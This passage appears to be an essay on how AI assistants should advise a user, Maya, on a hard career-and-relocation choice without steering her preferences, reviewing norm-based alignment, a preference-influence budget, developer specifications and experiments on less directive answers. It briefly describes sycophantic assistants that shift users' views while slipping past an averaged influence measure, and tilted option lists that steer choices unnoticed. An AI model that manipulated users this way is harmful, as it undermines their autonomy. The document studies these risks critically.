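
Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems to norms that suit their social roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. The assistant would still learn what Maya likes, but it would use this to work out how to help her rather than treat it as the thing to maximise.

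In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that she wants the same things in different settings. When a decision is hard, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. It respects her values, sometimes above her immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them. It also respects other people's values.

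An assistant that followed these norms would help Maya compare the two cities and then remain neutral, instead of concluding that the move looked like a good step. It could do this even though she had not ranked them before the chat. But someone has to judge whether her choice is hard. If the higher rent would use up the whole pay rise and she wanted the job only for the money, a neutral answer would be unhelpful.

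Companies could train models on such norms with few changes to current methods. Annotators in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators are then applying a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves. A company could write a standard for advice on hard choices and ask people or AI judges which answers meet it. Annotators could notice that an assistant claimed to know what Maya wants even if they don't know what she wants. Companies would still need better ways to collect labels, because annotators can lack a firm view about standards too.

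One objection is that somebody has to set the norms, and at present companies mostly do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. This needn't mean a majority vote. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might deserve a veto. For career advice, the people with a stake would include the user and relatives who depend on her.

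People may never agree, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have three replies to this:

- Developers could use the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated.
- Where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people can use different assistants with different norms.
- Agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to weigh everybody's preferences.

The last reply is the most convincing. Working out what people would agree to is much like working out what Maya would have wanted without AI, so it brings back the difficulty the norms were supposed to avoid. Separate assistants are a reasonable answer for private matters, but a slight lean towards careers is no longer a private matter when millions of people hear it.

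Assistants can also influence what people expect of advisers, as they did in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues. Users who are used to getting verdicts may come to think that a good assistant gives verdicts. Negotiating norms in public doesn't remove this problem, but it reduces it, because people would hear from others who disagree and wouldn't be in the middle of a decision.

A defender of preferences could argue, with some truth, that a norm is just a preference about how to be helped. But Maya may already have that preference before the chat, whereas she has none about the cities.

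### Limits on how preferences may develop

*Constructive Alignment*, which Kanwal and Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026, still gives the AI a target, the person's well-being over time, but lets the AI pursue it only in ways that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it limits | What the assistant might do for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Lasting conflict between her wants, goals, identity and values | Mention that the new job's hours would leave little time to visit her friends |
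| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction when she looks back | Raise what she might regret a year from now |
| Bounded influence | The gap between her preferences and those she would have had under a baseline | Avoid arguing hard for either city |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect what she prefers | Correct her idea of the rents, and at least not make it worse |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The loss of future options while it is unclear what she wants | Suggest asking the firm for more time or a trial period |

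In the formal version, the AI has to infer the person's preferences and beliefs, because it can't observe them directly. Four of the conditions have formulas, while empowerment has only a description. Bounded influence uses this quantity:

gap at step t = distance between her expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under the baseline

The gaps across all steps must total no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a maximum δ.

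Suppose Maya's leaning, on the scale from 0 (friends first) to 1 (career first), would have stayed at 0.5 for ten weeks without the assistant. If the assistant moves her to 0.7 in the first week and she stays there, the weekly gaps from 0.5 add up to 10 × 0.2 = 2. If it moves her by 0.02 a week, she also ends at 0.7, but the gaps add up to only 1.1. The budget therefore favours gradual change, which gives her more time to notice and object.

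The maximum works less well. Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far she may be from the baseline at any moment. With δ at 0.15, the rule would let the assistant move her by 0.14 in one evening, but the gradual change would break it in week eight. Limiting how much the gap may grow from one step to the next would fix this.

Using expected preferences is a bigger problem. Suppose an assistant agrees with the first hint in Maya's message, so it is equally likely to push her preference to 0.1 or 0.9. Her expected preference is still 0.5, so the measured gap is zero, even though she is certain to end up far from where she would have been. A sycophantic assistant could behave much like this. Comparing the full range of outcomes instead of the average would reveal the shift.

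Kanwal and Tran have not trained a system this way. To do so, a developer would need a model that predicts how a person's preferences change in response to different answers and ways of asking, much as Carroll and colleagues did in simulation for recommenders. The developer would also need evaluations that follow people over a long period rather than score single replies. Kanwal and Tran leave the distances, budgets and baseline open and describe each as partly a moral choice.

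To make the baseline more manageable, it suggests that an educational system could be compared with a human tutor instead of with no help at all. For Maya, the comparison could be with a careers adviser, and a company could randomly assign people to the AI or an adviser and compare what they come to want. This would assume that an ordinary adviser's influence is acceptable, which is debatable but at least explicit. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

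A harder problem is that reflection with an AI's help may not be independent of the AI, since even asking Maya what she would regret directs her attention. Kanwal and Tran can reply that the limit on influence still applies.

Reflection without AI isn't fully independent either. Maya would still hear from her sister, and might still decide on a bad day. A more realistic test is whether she would reach the same view with different help. She could talk to an assistant that starts with the case for staying, then to a friend, and then wait two days. If she still wants to go, her preference depends less on any one influence. A company could run the same test on groups by randomly varying how the assistant opens the conversation. The career trial by Soh and colleagues suggests that the kind of help can matter.

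### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Both companies still want their models to help users with what they are trying to do, but they add rules about influence.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while caring about their long-term well-being. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The constitution's test for manipulation is whether Claude would be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them; if not, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking, partly because Claude talks to so many people that it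 could shift a society's views in a way no single adviser could.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Model Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

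The new text addresses a problem close to Maya's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model should consider how she might respond to new information or more time to think, and can raise these points with her, for instance by mentioning that she may regret the angry email she is about to send. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

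OpenAI therefore uses a person's informed preferences as a reason for the assistant to bring something up, not as a reason to act on the person's behalf. This avoids much of the difficulty of estimating those preferences, because if the assistant wrongly predicts that Maya would miss her friends, she can correct it.

Two other rules affect Maya's case. Under the first, users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. If the assistant follows this rule, a hint in Maya's question won't determine the answer. Under the second, the model should use context, including memories of earlier chats, to understand what a user prefers. This helps it remember that she hates long commutes. But if an earlier chat persuaded her to put her career first, the assistant may later recall that view as a fact about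 her.

Under either document, an assistant could probably still recommend the move, since she asked for an opinion. It would have to be honest about its uncertainty and raise considerations she had overlooked. Neither company needs to know beforehand what she wanted in order to train an assistant to do this. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and is exploring new methods for teaching the values behind it. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

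Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. He criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The case of an angry email is fairly easy, because most people can guess what the sender will think tomorrow. Maya's case is harder because she may not have formed a preference yet.

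Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes more specific text that a company could add to such a document. Under this text, the AI would be a thoughtful and caring adviser but not a decision-maker, and would often ask clarifying questions before giving advice. The article includes leading models' answers to its example questions and reports that the models raised some relevant considerations less often than they should. It also warns against making the AI annoying or letting it push an agenda.

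A more serious complaint than annoyance is that withholding a recommendation is paternalistic. Maya is an adult who asked a direct question. If the assistant has a well-founded opinion and withholds it so that she will think for herself, it has decided what is good for her against her stated wish. This would do more harm to users without well-informed friends, who may have no one else to ask.

The complaint is right about an assistant that refuses to give an opinion even when a user insists. It is weaker against one that asks what kind of help the user wants, or that gives the considerations before its recommendation. Most of the people who donated their chat data didn't lean towards being told what to do, so a company has some reason to make deliberation the default, as long as users can easily skip it.

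### Asking first and laying out options

Developers can also change how an assistant answers without settling what it should be aligned to. The assistant could ask for the user's view before giving its own, offer several readings of a situation, or set out options without choosing one. Cheng and colleagues tested ways to make models do this more. They call an answer oracular if it supplies the interpretation, decision or words itself. If someone is unsure about doing a PhD, an answer that advises her to do one is oracular, even if there is good evidence for the advice. Describing what PhD programmes involve or helping her reflect would be non-oracular.

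The researchers first added a sentence about the user's goal to each prompt. All seven models gave fewer oracular answers when the sentence described someone who wanted to work the matter out for themselves, and more when it described someone who wanted a fast answer. The researchers then let the models pick the user's goal from these two descriptions and a third, a wish to learn. The three proprietary models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet) picked the wish for a fast answer in 49–58% of cases, while four small open models did so in at most 8%. Just telling models to think about users' long-term goals didn't change their answers.

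The second method was further training for the four open models. For each of 6,821 prompts that had received oracular answers, the researchers had Gemini write an alternative answer that left more of the judgement to the user. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They marked the alternative as preferred in every pair, though nobody had chosen it. They were using a method designed for learning preferences to teach a norm, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say RLHF already does. The training reduced oracular answers about as much as the prompts did.

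A standard reward model gave lower scores to the less oracular answers, and the models that changed most scored lowest. The trained models asked more clarifying questions, which seem less helpful in the moment. A company that trained its assistant to ask questions and then optimized it against an ordinary reward model could undo that training. Human raters' immediate choices also slightly favoured the ordinary answers, so training on them could have the same effect.

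In these tests, the researchers judged the answers but didn't track what users wanted before and after reading them. The tests therefore show that developers can produce such answers, but not that users keep or clarify the views they had before.

Several experiments cast doubt on whether asking first is enough. The South Korean savers all chose a portfolio before they saw the AI's recommendation, and most still revised their choice. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people judged the faces before seeing the AI's answer each time, but their initial answers still drifted towards the AI's. People who named a provisional donation mostly stayed close to it, but the AI had usually told them that the amount was fine. Asking first does record people's initial preferences, so they and the company can see how much those preferences changed.

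A trial could test whether asking a user which way she is leaning before advising her also protects her. Researchers would put this question to a random half of the users. Within each half, they would randomly vary which of two options the AI recommended. If the recommendations had less effect on the choices of those who had stated a leaning, asking first would have reduced the AI's influence. But it might have done so either by preserving a real preference or by turning a guess into a commitment. To help distinguish these, the researchers could ask some users how firmly they held their view and follow up with everyone after a few months.

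For someone like Maya, "Which way are you leaning?" may be the wrong opening question, since she could make up a preference just to answer it. Asking what she is unsure about would commit her to less. The assistant should also accept "I don't know" and not press her for numbers.

When someone is deciding whether to move, an AI can lay out options instead of giving a verdict, but the choice of options and their order can steer her too. A list with seven points for moving and three for staying amounts to a recommendation. Even a balanced list can tilt her decision if it includes an unattractive third option, through what is known as the decoy effect.

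Developers can reduce this influence but not eliminate it. An assistant could randomize the order of its list. The order Maya saw would still affect her, but it would no longer push all users the same way. The assistant could also ask her to list her own options before adding any. Choosing which considerations to include is harder to randomize, because some are more important than others.

A tilted list may also be harder to resist than an open recommendation. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing experiments, most participants didn't notice the bias that shifted their attitudes. If the assistant tells Maya to go, she knows what it favours and can notice whether she is disappointed. So the assistant may do better to help her set out the options and her doubts, ask whether she wants its opinion, and, if she does, give it plainly with the best case against it.
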